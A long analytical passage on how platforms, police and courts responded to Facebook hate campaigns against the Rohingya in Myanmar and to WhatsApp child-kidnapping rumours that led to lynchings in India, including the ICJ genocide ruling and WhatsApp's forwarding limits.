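The table has no figures for 2016 and 2017, the years of the army's operations in Rakhine. The numbers up to June 2018 come from Stecklow, who took the earliest ones from messages that Facebook employees had sent to activists. Before the Manila hires, English speakers in Manila reviewed material from Myanmar. One told Stecklow that when they did not understand a post, they said so and left it to the client. Even with 60 reviewers, Facebook had one for every 300,000 users in the country.

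Software could not make up the shortage, partly because of how people typed Burmese. Computers store each character as a number, and an international standard called Unicode sets the number for each character. Most phones in Myanmar used an older font, Zawgyi, which gave some of the same numbers to different characters. The same word could therefore be stored as two different strings of numbers, and a program that searched for a slur in one form missed it in the other. A Facebook official admitted to Stecklow that the company's systems had trouble with Burmese script for this reason. Facebook's translation tool also made errors, and turned a post that called for killing every Muslim in the country into an English sentence about not having a rainbow in Myanmar.

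The company therefore relied on users to report hateful posts. The reporting tool had several steps, and activists complained about it in a private Facebook group where they could talk to company staff. David Madden, who founded a Yangon technology hub called Phandeeyar, said he and his colleagues contacted Facebook "many dozens" of times, and he had warned about a dozen of its employees in person at headquarters in 2015. Others had been warning the company since 2013. Stecklow quotes Madden as saying that the mechanisms for removing hate speech before it did harm "don't work". In urgent cases, it worked best to know a senior employee by name, as the groups did in September 2017.

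Opening an office in Myanmar would have helped Facebook with language and contacts, but it would also have given the authorities employees to arrest or pressure. Hiring more reviewers in a safe country, with someone on call at night, would have been a better remedy.

Reviewers also made mistakes, such as deciding that a post urging people to kill a journalist as a "terrorist" did not break Facebook's rules. Users had shared it thousands of times before the company took it down. Reuters collected more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya and other Muslims, most of which were still online in early August 2018, almost a year after the army's operations began. The day after Reuters published its findings, Facebook acknowledged that it had been "too slow", according to NDTV's *Facebook Says It Was Too Slow to Fight Hate Speech in Myanmar*.

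Facebook then moved quickly. According to Devex's *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond*, it acted on about 64,000 items of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 and said that its own systems had found 63 per cent of them before any user reported them, up from 13 per cent in the last quarter of 2017. These figures cover only the material that Facebook removed, so they cannot show how much it missed. Victoire Rio, who led a network of Myanmar groups that monitored technology companies, told Frontier Myanmar that moderation errors had visibly increased in the same quarter. She also welcomed Facebook's support for the country's move to Unicode, which may have mattered more in the long run than the hiring.

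### The army's campaign

The best evidence of the army's use of Facebook comes from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in the country. Its analysts identified a network of 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or had links to. One of them, belonging to the commander-in-chief's office, had about 2.9 million followers. Between July and December 2017, 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 items of hate speech, which described the Rohingya as animals and as a threat to the survival of Buddhism.

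That is about 55 items a day for six months. Removing one of them within the hour would have left the other 54, and more would have come the next day. Doubling is also a poor model of this kind of spread. Quick removal can catch a rumour that starts with one person while it is still small, but a page with 2.9 million followers has its audience before it posts anything. The fitting remedy was to remove the pages and the people behind them from Facebook, which did not depend on anyone reading a particular post in time.

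On 27 August 2018, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages with almost 12 million followers between them and banned the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. The army's operations had begun a year and two days earlier, on 25 August 2017, and more than 700,000 Rohingya had since fled to Bangladesh.

On the same day, a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council had set up in 2017 published its main findings. It called Facebook a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hate in a country where most users took Facebook to be the internet. It judged the company's response "slow and ineffective" and regretted that Facebook would not supply figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

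By then Facebook had commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, and it published the assessment in November 2018. Facebook accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 it had not done enough to keep people from using its platform to incite violence. BSR also argued that Facebook alone could not make the changes Myanmar needed. The assessment is weaker evidence about 2017 than the UN mission's work, because Facebook paid for it and BSR looked largely at future risks, such as the 2020 election. Facebook's admission is still useful evidence, since companies seldom concede such failings without reason. Facebook later wrote emergency procedures for countries at risk.

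Amnesty International argued in its 2022 report, *The Social Atrocity*, that Facebook's main failure was a ranking system that actively spread hatred of the Rohingya by favouring whatever users reacted to, rather than the delay in removing posts. According to the report, Facebook designed stickers for a 2014 Burmese campaign against hate speech, with messages such as "Think before you share". Activists found that when people put the stickers under a hateful post, the ranking system counted them as engagement and showed the post to more people. Amnesty also quoted internal Facebook research from 2016, which concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. That research concerned political groups in Germany, so it supports a general claim about the system's design but does not measure its effect in Myanmar. If Amnesty is right, hiring more reviewers would have left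 the main cause in place, while changing the ranking system would have slowed the spread of hateful posts without anyone having to read them.

### How much Facebook caused

McLaughlin's article opens by claiming that the Mandalay riots "wouldn't have happened without Facebook". That may well be true of Mandalay. The accusation was already on a website, but it went viral only after Wirathu shared it, and a post gave the brothers' names and addresses hours before the crowd arrived. The claim is less convincing for riots in Myanmar generally. In 2012, when about one person in a hundred used the internet, violence between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine killed around 200 people and drove some 140,000 from their homes. In 2013, when few people were online yet, a riot in the town of Meiktila killed more than 40.

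There is strong evidence that the military systematically used Facebook to make people hate the Rohingya before the killings of 2017, and that Facebook acted late despite years of warnings. Nobody has shown how many people would have died if it had acted sooner. The soldiers who carried out the attacks were under orders, and the army could also reach people through newspapers and television. Facebook probably had more influence on the civilians who joined in and on the much larger number who approved or kept quiet. The UN mission criticised the company harshly, but said that the extent to which posts and messages had led to violence still needed independent examination. Facebook holds most of the data that such a study would need.

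### The courts

The Gambia, a small, mostly Muslim country in West Africa, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) on 11 November 2019, and the case took seven years. The court settles disputes between states, and the 1948 Genocide Convention allows one state that has signed it to bring a case against another.

| Date | Step | Time since 25 August 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2019 | The Gambia files its case | 2 years 2 months |
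| 23 January 2020 | The court orders Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts | 2 years 5 months |
| 22 July 2022 | The court rejects Myanmar's objections to hearing the case | 4 years 11 months |
| 12–29 January 2026 | Hearings on the merits | 8 years 5 months |
| 19 November 2026 | Judgment | 9 years 3 months |

The quickest step was the provisional measures order of January 2020. The International Court of Justice issued it unanimously 73 days after The Gambia filed its case and gave Myanmar four months to report on its compliance. Even urgent court orders take months, and the court could not act until a state had brought a case.

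At the hearings in January 2026, Jessica Jones, one of The Gambia's lawyers, called a video of a soldier that appeared on Facebook in August 2017 "clear encouragement of genocidal violence", according to UN News' *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears* (2026).

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, the first time it had found a state responsible for committing genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment, the court accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people had died and found that the army had wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages. It also held that Myanmar had failed in its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain the civilians who joined the attacks. The six dissenting judges did not doubt that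 the army had committed grave abuses, but they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain its conduct, so intent to destroy the group was not the only reasonable inference.

The judges treated the army's Facebook posts as part of the evidence of intent. They wrote that the hate campaign, together with decades of discriminatory laws, "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But by fourteen votes to one they rejected the separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide. Solomon (2026) explains in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* that the court accepted that the posts encouraged violence and hatred, but was not satisfied that they were written with the specific intent to destroy the Rohingya or that they appealed directly for genocide.

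The two rulings are consistent, because the court inferred genocidal intent from Myanmar's conduct as a whole but declined to infer it from the posts alone. If 10,000 dehumanising posts by an army in the middle of a genocide do not amount to incitement to genocide, a platform that waits for posts to meet that threshold will remove almost nothing in time, so its own rules have to apply well below it.

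The judgment is final. The court gave Myanmar two years to report on the property it has restored and the compensation it proposes. It also told Myanmar to investigate suspects and allow refugees to return safely. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). The court made no finding on Facebook's conduct because it has no power to judge a company.

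In December 2021 a woman identified as Jane Doe sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in California for at least $150 billion on behalf of a proposed class of Rohingya refugees. She argued that Facebook was a defective product because it rewarded users for extreme posts, amplified them, and gave people no way to report them in Burmese. A district judge dismissed the case because she had sued after the two-year time limit had passed.

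On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. The judges held that choosing which posts to show to which users is a publisher's work, so the law protected Meta even if the refugees' account of its algorithm was true, a question they did not decide. The refugees had also asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar, but their own expert could find no case there against a social media company.

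The complaint about reporting in Burmese was the most relevant to the speed of response, but it failed on procedural grounds. The same appeals court had held in 2025 that a claim over a faulty reporting system could survive Section 230, because a duty to let people report a post does not treat the company as the post's publisher. But the refugees' lawyers had mentioned the English-only reporting tool only once in their opening brief, and the judges ruled that they had forfeited the argument. Another plaintiff could still raise it by briefing it more fully.

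All three judges wrote or joined separate opinions saying that their court had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. Two urged a larger panel of the court to reconsider whether the law should cover recommendations at all. The plaintiffs asked for such a rehearing, and Meta opposed it in June 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

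## The WhatsApp lynchings in India, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 and 2018, a rumour spread in India that gangs of strangers were stealing children, and mobs killed about thirty people they took for kidnappers. India was WhatsApp's largest market, with more than 200 million users. WhatsApp, which Facebook has owned since 2014, could not read its users' messages because it had encrypted them end to end since 2016. In Myanmar, Facebook could have read the posts that spread hatred if it had had enough Burmese speakers.

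### Counting the dead

No government body kept a tally, so news organisations made their own. The best documented tally is the BBC's *Social media rumours in India*. Its journalists searched more than 30 million English-language news articles published between February 2014 and July 2018 and narrowed them by keyword to 6,000 incidents. They accepted a death only if a wire agency and a news website had reported it or, when no agency had, if at least three news websites had.

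BuzzFeed News' *Vicious Rumors Spread Like Wildfire On WhatsApp* counts only lynchings that public officials blamed on WhatsApp messages, while the Indian broadcaster News18 (2018) counted killings over the kidnapping rumour. A Pulitzer Center report on the killings gives another figure from IndiaSpend, a data journalism site.

| Who counted | Period | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Two years to July 2018 | 23 | 31 |
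| IndiaSpend | January 2017 to July 2018 | 69, not all fatal | 33 |
| News18 | One year to June 2018 | Not given | 22 |
| BOOM | First half of 2018 | 18 | 23 |
| BuzzFeed News | From May 2018 | 16 | 29 |

The Indian Express counted 27 deaths in nine states over about a year. The totals are closer than expected given the different counting methods, but all are probably too low. A search of English-language news misses deaths that only a local paper reported, and the BBC's rule excludes those that no news agency or second website carried.

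Twenty of the BBC's 23 incidents happened between April and July 2018. Some of that increase may reflect heavier press coverage, since editors look for more cases once a story becomes national, but it is too steep for coverage alone to explain.

### The video from Karachi

One of the clips behind the panic came from an advertisement commissioned in 2016 by Roshni Helpline, a Pakistani charity that looks for missing children. The clip looks like security-camera footage. Boys are playing cricket in a street when two helmeted men on a motorbike ride up, lift a small boy off the ground and drive away with him. In the original, the men bring the boy back and unfurl a banner about how quickly someone can kidnap a child in Karachi. Somebody cut off that ending, and the BBC estimates that mobs roused by the shortened clip killed ten people.

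Karen Rebelo of BOOM exposed the trick on 23 May 2017, after police had linked the clip to seven deaths in the eastern state of Jharkhand. She had noticed that the girls in the clip did not tie their headscarves in an Indian way, and eventually found a longer version on YouTube. Her article also covered photographs of rows of dead children, supposedly victims of organ thieves. The children had been killed in the 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria.

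An accurate correction of both the clip and the photographs was online more than a year before the killings in Karbi Anglong and Rainpada, but it made little difference. The clip spread through the southern state of Tamil Nadu in 2018, and the police believe that the Syrian photographs added to the fear around Rainpada. BOOM found the same photographs circulating again that November. Fact-checkers could publish corrections online, but nobody could deliver them to the private groups where people were watching the clip.

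The text messages changed from place to place. One said that 400 people had landed in a city to traffic children, and News18 found versions naming Hyderabad, Bangalore, Chennai and Karbi Anglong. The Tamil Nadu version said the 400 were North Indians. Other messages imitated local police bulletins. None of this took much skill. Rebelo told the Pulitzer Center that most viral fakes were real pictures, trimmed or presented in a new context.

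### Karbi Anglong, 8 June 2018

Messages shared in Assam, in north-east India, warned of hundreds of strangers, some disguised as beggars, who slipped into houses at night, according to Macau Daily Times' *Rumors spread on social media fuel deadly mob attacks*. The messages had been circulating for only a few days when Nilotpal Das, a 29-year-old musician, and Abhijit Nath, a 30-year-old businessman, drove from the city of Guwahati to a waterfall in the hill district of Karbi Anglong.

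Late in the day a villager confronted the two friends as they sat by a stream, according to an AFP report in the Oman Observer. They quarrelled, and the friends drove off in a hurry. The villager then rang the next village and said kidnappers were on their way. A shopkeeper told News18 that the warning, which by then mentioned a black car with an abducted child inside, reached some men drinking at a roadside eatery. They called others. A crowd of about 200 stopped the car at Panjuri Kachari and beat both men to death, although village elders tried to hold the crowd back.

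Early reports said the friends had stopped to ask for directions. The police later attributed the attack to the phone calls instead, and The Quint reports that they treated the man from the first quarrel as the prime suspect. If the police were right, the escalation window was the time it took to drive from one village to the next.

No emergency response could have arrived in that time. The police station responsible was in Dokmoka, 16 kilometres away. A patrol that left at the moment of the call would have needed at least a quarter of an hour on a good road, and this was a rainy night in the hills. WhatsApp could not have intervened either, because this was an ordinary telephone call. The forwarded messages had prepared people to believe the caller, so the time to act was the few days when those messages were spreading. By the time Bora reported in the Tribune that the authorities had issued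 an alert about rumours on social media, the police had arrested 16 people for the killings.

### Rainpada, 1 July 2018

The five men attacked at Rainpada lived for well over an hour after the first blows, long enough that the police could have made a difference. Accounts from BuzzFeed News and the Pulitzer Center together describe that morning. The men got off a bus at about nine, and one of them offered a biscuit to a girl. A 22-year-old student began to question them. At about 9.30 Sakharam Pawar, a member of the village council, heard shouting and went to look. Some 40 people were beating the five men while a few hundred others cheered.

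The beating went on for about an hour while a small group begged the crowd to wait for the police. Pawar and a few others then got the men into the council office. It was market day, which drew people from more than 20 villages, and over the next 40 minutes the crowd outside grew into the thousands. By these timings, the final attack came at around eleven.

The time the police heard about it is harder to establish. The accounts that agree best are in the first two rows of the table below. One is from Vishwas Gangurde, the mason who rang the police, and the other is from Outlook India's *Maharashtra Dhule Lynching*, a wire report based on police statements.

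| Account | Police informed | Police at the village | Officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangurde, to Scroll.in | Some time after 9.30 | Nearly two hours after his call | Five or six |
| Outlook India | About 10 | About noon | Six |
| The Quint | About 11 | About noon | Not given |
| Pulitzer Center | Officers sent just after 11 | Almost an hour later | Not given |
| The Wire | 12.15 | Noon, by another constable's account | About 35 |

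The times in the last row conflict, since one constable puts the team's arrival at the village earlier than the other puts the first call. The 35 officers probably include reinforcements. Sub-inspector Yogesh Khatkal, who led the six, is the officer who gave The Quint the later time of 11. A two-hour delay now looks more likely than a one-hour delay, because a report based on the police's own statements supports Gangurde's account over the one more favorable to the police.

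If the station knew at ten and the drive took an hour, a team that left at once would have arrived at about the time the mob broke in. But six officers might not have been enough. When they arrived, a crowd of about 3,000 attacked them and injured three. The officers charged with batons, but the crowd soon regrouped, and they called for help from their station at Pimpalner, at least 20 kilometres away. The district headquarters was about 100 kilometres away. After the officers had put the bodies in their vehicle, the mob threatened to set fire to it and to them unless people could check that the victims were dead. To save the men, the police needed to send many more officers and get them there sooner.

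The first public correction was fast by comparison. Two hours after the killings, two officers went to a cable television station in Dhule city and ordered the editor to broadcast a warning against the rumours. They wrote it with him in half an hour, and it scrolled across the screen for 48 hours. The channel had more than 100,000 viewers, all in Dhule district. It had none in Malegaon, in the next district, where a crowd attacked a family that night over the same rumour.

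### Why the institutions were slow

Police officers from Pimpalner to Mumbai complained to the Pulitzer Center that encryption prevented them from finding out who had started a message. The government asked WhatsApp in August 2018 and again in October to make messages traceable. WhatsApp refused because it would have had to keep a permanent record of every private message.

Tracing would have helped with prosecutions, but it is hard to see how it could have sped up the response at Rainpada, where the clips had been circulating for months. Police in Karbi Anglong found out who had filmed the killing there without tracing, by questioning more than 300 people who had shared the footage, according to an admiring opinion piece, EastMojo's *Centre returns anti-lynching bills of Rajasthan, Manipur for clarification* (2026).

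It would have been more useful to search for copies of the Karachi clip, which BOOM had already debunked, but encryption prevented WhatsApp from doing so. Facebook had been able to search for copies of the chain letters on Messenger.

The company was also hard to reach and had no staff in India. When the information technology ministry publicly rebuked it two days after Rainpada, WhatsApp replied within a day, and it limited forwarding in India later that month. In August, after a warning from the Supreme Court, it appointed an officer based in the United States to handle complaints from India, and in November it appointed a head of Indian operations. Police in Dhule had made no progress with the company when they tried to help a girl whose Facebook account had been hacked, and one of them asked a visiting reporter for the email address of somebody there.

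Language and literacy also limited the reach of the corrections. People around Rainpada speak Ahirani, but the police wrote their warnings in Marathi, the main language of the state, for newspapers, pamphlets and the television ticker. Only 63 per cent of people in the area could read. Pawar, the councillor, could not read, and his old phone could not run WhatsApp. He heard the kidnapping rumour from his neighbours and their children, but the printed denials did not spread by word of mouth.

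After the killings, a local charity toured the district with a 16-minute play in Ahirani. Its performers asked for a police escort in case villagers mistook them for kidnappers.

Accounts also differ on how much the police had done before the murders. The superintendent, M. Ramkumar, said his force had been sending out warnings for six weeks. BuzzFeed News reported that during this period the authorities were trying to think of ways to warn people, until the murders "jolted them into action". The banner against rumours at the entrance to Rainpada went up a week after the murders. If BuzzFeed's version is nearer the truth, Rainpada is weaker evidence on whether early warnings work, because the village may hardly have received any.

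### Telangana

Rema Rajeshwari, the police chief of two rural districts in the southern state of Telangana, acted early. Her constables regularly visited the villages assigned to them, and in the spring of 2018 some noticed that families who normally slept outdoors in the heat were staying behind locked doors. The families had seen the kidnapping videos. Rajeshwari sent officers from village to village with drummers and folk singers to draw an audience, and the officers explained that the videos were false. Officers also joined village WhatsApp groups so that they would see new rumours and people could ask about them.

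Unlike the warnings in Dhule, the campaign reached people in their own language through an officer they knew, and they did not need to be able to read. It also began before a crowd had gathered around any stranger. Newspapers around the world praised it because nobody died over the rumour in the roughly 400 villages it covered, although mobs killed people elsewhere in Telangana that May.

That record is only weak evidence that the campaign worked. If IndiaSpend's 69 attacks had been spread at random across India's roughly 640,000 villages, the expected number in any 400 would be 69 × 400 / 640,000, or about 0.04. Even if Rajeshwari's districts were ten times as dangerous as the average, they would have had roughly a two in three chance of having no attacks without any campaign. Deaths are too rare to test a measure in two districts. It would have been more informative to record how often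 villagers called the police about a stranger instead of attacking him.

After at least nine killings in Jharkhand in 2017, people in Jamshedpur and other cities marched in protest, and the marches made it widely known that the WhatsApp message about kidnappers was fake. News18 reports that over the following days, villagers who caught supposed kidnappers handed them to the police. The killings themselves may also have frightened people into caution, but crowds did change how they treated the people they caught.

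### WhatsApp, prejudice or impunity

Several scholars thought the argument over WhatsApp missed the main cause. In *On WhatsApp, Rumours, and Lynchings* (2019), the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun argued that the focus on the app drew attention away from mob violence itself and from the state's failure to deal with it. Mobs in India had killed people before WhatsApp. BuzzFeed News cites reports of more than 2,000 lynchings between 2000 and 2012.

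The two cases partly support her view. A telephone call gathered the mob in Karbi Anglong, and much of Rainpada had heard the rumour only in conversation. But weak policing and old suspicions were also present in 2016, so they cannot explain why 20 fatal attacks came within four months of 2018. By then the rumour had changed, and it reached more people because cheap data had brought millions of villagers online. The older causes better explain why the same message led to a killing in one village and only to locked doors in the next.

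*WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a London School of Economics study by Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, looked at the people who passed the messages on. It drew on 65 interviews and 16 focus groups held in 2019 with about 275 WhatsApp users in four large states. The researchers also interviewed ten experts and examined more than 1,000 items that users had chosen to show them. WhatsApp funded the study through a research award, but the report is critical of the company.

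Its best-known finding is that people spread the misinformation behind mob violence mostly because of prejudice and ideology, and less because of ignorance or inexperience with phones. Hindu men of the upper and middle castes who were good with technology were more likely to share hateful material than lower-caste, Muslim, female or rural users, particularly those with little experience with technology. People judged a message mainly by who had sent it. They would accept even an implausible story from a sender they respected, and some who had doubts kept quiet out of deference.

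That finding comes mainly from a different kind of lynching, in which Hindu mobs attacked Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste order) over rumours about beef or cattle. For kidnapping rumours, Banaji and colleagues see no clear pattern in the caste or religion of attackers or victims. They attribute those rumours to a general mistrust of strangers and a strong trust in the group the message came from. Some people also believed it was their civic duty to threaten suspicious outsiders, or liked being the first in the village with the news.

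The narrower finding fits both cases. Families near Rainpada kept their children home from school and lost money by staying out of the fields, so they evidently believed the story. Police said that 26 of the 28 people they arrested were between 20 and 25 and used WhatsApp, so they were probably familiar with the technology. The victims there came from a despised community, but in Karbi Anglong they were well-off young men from the state capital, and the mob was from a poor hill village. Das pleaded with his attackers that he was Assamese, evidently thinking that they had mistaken him for an outsider and that correcting them might save his life.

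The researchers wanted WhatsApp to prioritise reports of kidnapping rumours and to consider a "beacon" that would warn users about dangerous falsehoods. Both ideas depend on users reporting messages, since the company cannot see them. The study found that people often did not report messages from those they respected.

The political scientist Niraja Gopal Jayal blamed impunity, arguing that people join a lynch mob because they do not expect to be punished. BK Singh, a senior police officer in Bengaluru, said much the same to News18 after a mob killed a labourer there. Dozens of people at Rainpada filmed the attack and posted it to WhatsApp groups, so they can hardly have been worried about arrest. The police used the footage to identify them. Hundreds of villagers fled within hours, which suggests that they did fear punishment, but only after the attack.

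Impunity explains the cattle killings better than the WhatsApp lynchings. In June 2017 a mob in Jharkhand killed Alimuddin Ansari, a Muslim trader, because it believed he was carrying beef. A court sentenced 11 men to life in prison in March 2018. That summer the High Court released eight of them on bail while they appealed, and a government minister, Jayant Sinha, welcomed them with garlands. No politician gave the men accused in the Rainpada case a similar welcome. Their lawyers told BuzzFeed News that the men had no regrets as long as their children were safe. People who think they are rescuing a child are not weighing the odds of a prison sentence, and a harsher or quicker sentence might not have deterred them.

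### The courts

On 17 July 2018, sixteen days after Rainpada, the Supreme Court ruled in *Tehseen S. Poonawalla v. Union of India*, a case that had begun as a petition against cow vigilantes. The court instructed every state to make a senior police officer in each district responsible for preventing mob violence. The police were to disperse mobs, register cases without delay and act against people who spread inflammatory messages. Courts were to protect witnesses and, according to The Quint's *Between Murder and Mob Lynching*, ordinarily impose the maximum sentence on those they convicted.

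The court also directed a designated court in each district to hear lynching cases day by day and finish them preferably within six months of taking up the charges. The limit covered cases already pending, so it applied to both killings described here.

| Victims | Killed | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alimuddin Ansari, Jharkhand | 29 June 2017 | 11 life sentences, March 2018 | Under 9 months |
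| Deben Dutta, Assam | 31 August 2019 | 25 convicted, October 2020 | About 14 months |
| Five men at Rainpada | 1 July 2018 | 7 life sentences, February 2024 | 5 years 7 months |
| Das and Nath, Karbi Anglong | 8 June 2018 | 20 life sentences, April 2026 | 7 years 10 months |

Ansari's case preceded the Supreme Court's ruling. According to Newslaundry's *Jharkhand lynching* (2018), it moved quickly because the state's High Court fast-tracked and monitored it. A mob killed Dutta, a doctor, at a tea estate. G. V. Siva Prasad, who led that investigation, had also led the one in Karbi Anglong, in the same state. One of the two cases ended in about a year, and the other took nearly eight.

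The police did not cause the delay in Karbi Anglong. The Sentinel's *DOKMOKA case* (2018) reports that four days after the killings, Siva Prasad said he was trying to get the case on a fast track. By then he had arrested 27 people for the killings and five more over material on social media. EastMojo reports that he filed an 828-page charge sheet within 83 days. Under the Supreme Court's time limit, counted from the charge sheet, the trial should have finished early in 2019, but it took about fifteen times as long as the Court had allowed.

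The case slowed down in court. The accused and the witnesses came from the same place, and some were related. More than half of the witnesses who had named attackers before a magistrate withdrew their evidence at the trial, amid allegations of intimidation. The High Court moved the trial to another town and refused two defence lawyers protection from arrest, because there was material suggesting they had tried to influence witnesses. Defence lawyers then stayed away from the trial for months. Three of the accused claimed they had been minors at the time of the attack, which led to further hearings.

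On 20 April 2026 the court convicted 20 of the 45 people on trial and acquitted 25 for lack of evidence, The Wire reported. The court sentenced the 20 to life in prison later that week. EastMojo credits the convictions to forensic evidence, recovered objects and the early statements to the magistrate, which held up when witness testimony did not. The delay still did some of the damage to the case, because each extra year gave neighbours and relatives more time to pressure anyone who had talked.

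At Rainpada the police did not register a case until about ten at night, some eleven hours after the attack, because, they said, the whole team was at the scene. Modak reports in the Indian Express that the Dhule court convicted seven men of murder, kidnapping and assault. The judge compared disinformation on social media to a tornado and recorded that the five victims had told the local police they were in the area to beg because of famine at home. The station that took the call therefore already had the information to tell the crowd who the men were.

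In its 2018 ruling the Supreme Court also recommended that parliament make lynching a separate offence. Parliament did so in a new criminal code, which took effect on 1 July 2024. The code covers murder by a group of five or more on grounds such as race, caste, community, place of birth or language, "or any other like ground". A prosecutor could fit a cattle lynching into that definition fairly easily. Whether it covers a crowd that kills strangers because it believes they steal children would depend on how a court interprets "any other like ground".

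## Forwarding limits and network shutdowns, 2018 to 2022

WhatsApp acted on the Indian lynchings long before most of the courts did. On 19 July 2018, eighteen days after the killings at Rainpada, it announced a limit on how many chats a user could forward a message to at once. The company could not read the messages, so it slowed all forwarding, whether the messages were true or false. Governments can take the blunter step of a network shutdown, which cuts internet access or blocks particular services. Sri Lanka's government ordered one in March 2018, while mobs were burning Muslim homes around the city of Kandy. Both measures can be used in the first hours, when little is known, because neither requires anyone to establish what is true.

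### WhatsApp's limits

The first version of WhatsApp let a user forward a message to 256 chats. The company lowered that number in stages.

| Date | Most chats a user could forward to at once |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | 20, but 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 everywhere |
| April 2020 | 1 for a message already forwarded more than five times, 5 for any other |

WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside media messages in India (Fortune 2018). According to Nieman Lab, the company extended India's forwarding limit to the rest of the world after a six-month test, saying the limit had significantly reduced forwarding.

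WhatsApp also labelled forwarded messages, and in 2019 it added a double arrow to those forwarded many times, to show that they had not originated with a close contact. The arrow addressed the trust in senders that Banaji and colleagues described, because users could see that the cousin who sent the video had not made it. It could not help people like Pawar, the Rainpada councillor, who heard the rumour from neighbours.

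The limits were looser than they looked because a chat could be a group, and a group could then have up to 256 members. A user could forward a video to five full groups, reaching 1,280 people in one action, and then do it again, whereas India's 2012 cap on text messages had limited a sender to five. MacRumors (2020) pointed out that the stricter rule of April 2020 did not prevent mass forwarding either, but made it laborious. Copying a text into a new message also avoided the count.

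The evidence that people forwarded less comes from WhatsApp itself. On 7 April 2020 it said that its earlier limits had cut total forwards worldwide by 25%. Later that month it reported that highly forwarded messages had dropped by 70% since the new rule, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020). The second figure covers only about two weeks at the start of the pandemic and only the messages that the rule targeted, so a large fall was to be expected. Neither figure separates rumours about kidnappers from harmless messages such as jokes and prayers.

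The effect of a 25% cut in forwarding depends on how contagious a message is. If everyone who receives a warning forwards it to four new people, it reaches 100,000 people in nine rounds. If each person forwards it to three instead, it takes eleven rounds, a short delay if each round lasts minutes. A duller message that each recipient forwards to an average of 1.2 people would keep spreading without the cut, but the cut would lower that average to 0.9 and the message would die out. A limit of this strength could therefore prevent a great deal of forwarding while barely slowing the messages most likely to bring out a mob.

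### A model of the delay

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed independent test of the limits, and it relies on simulation. The researchers could not see private chats, so they used open invitation links to join public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. They saved everything posted from 60 days before a national election to 15 days after. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users.

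Melo and colleagues tracked images, since these usually pass from phone to phone unchanged. They identified copies by hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of files. About 80% of the images disappeared within two days. In India, more than half of the repeat posts of an image came within ten minutes of the previous one, compared with a fifth in the other two countries. Looking for the reason, they found more automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups.

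Next they built a network by linking groups that shared a member. In India, 93% of the groups belonged to a single connected cluster, and a message needed about three steps on average to get from one group to another.

Melo and colleagues then simulated a message spreading through the network like a disease. Each user was susceptible (had not seen the message), exposed (had received it in a group) or infected (had passed it on). One random user first sent the message to a limited number of groups. Every member of those groups became exposed, and each had a fixed chance of forwarding it in turn. The researchers ran the simulation with forwarding limits of 256, 20 and 5 groups and varied how contagious the message was.

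The limits slowed the message but did not stop it. Melo and colleagues report a slowdown of about tenfold in their results and, compared with the limit of 256, of up to a hundredfold in their conclusions. The limits failed to stop the message partly because nobody in the basic model ever loses interest, so a message eventually reaches nearly everyone and a limit can only change how long that takes. A second version gave each message a fixed lifetime. With a limit of five groups, a message that lasted 100 steps reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 steps reached almost all of them. At around 50 steps, many users had seen the message but few had passed it on, and Melo and colleagues suggest disabling forwarding for that item at that point.

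To convert steps into minutes, the simulation made each user wait before forwarding, and one version took the waits from the time gaps in the real data. With the limit of five, 60% of the Indian users had seen the message within 200 minutes. The message took about two days to reach half the users in Brazil and more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia. The Indian figure is probably too fast for ordinary villagers, because the spam accounts shortened the gaps. It also leaves out private chats, where most conversation takes place.

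If the limit slows a message tenfold, it gains about three hours, because the same Indian audience would otherwise have seen the message in about 20 minutes. In Mandalay the crowd gathered several hours after Wirathu shared the brothers' addresses, and three more hours would have helped if anyone at Facebook had been ready to act. At Rainpada the clips had been circulating for months, so three hours would have made no difference. In Karbi Anglong the mob gathered after a warning by telephone, which a forwarding limit would not have slowed.

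Slowing a message's spread helps an institution most when it is already responding. If a message's doubling time rises from two hours to 20, its audience grows over six hours by a factor of 2^(6/20), or about 1.2, rather than by a factor of 8. Police who need six hours to issue a warning would then have almost the same number of people to reach as when they started, but the slower spread doesn't help police who never issue one.

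MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) described the purpose of the limit as "giving truth a chance to catch up with falsehoods". But a forwarded correction is subject to the same limit as the rumour, and usually starts later. It can catch up only if it also spreads some other way, such as through the ticker on the cable channel in Dhule or the drummers whom Rajeshwari sent round the villages of Telangana.

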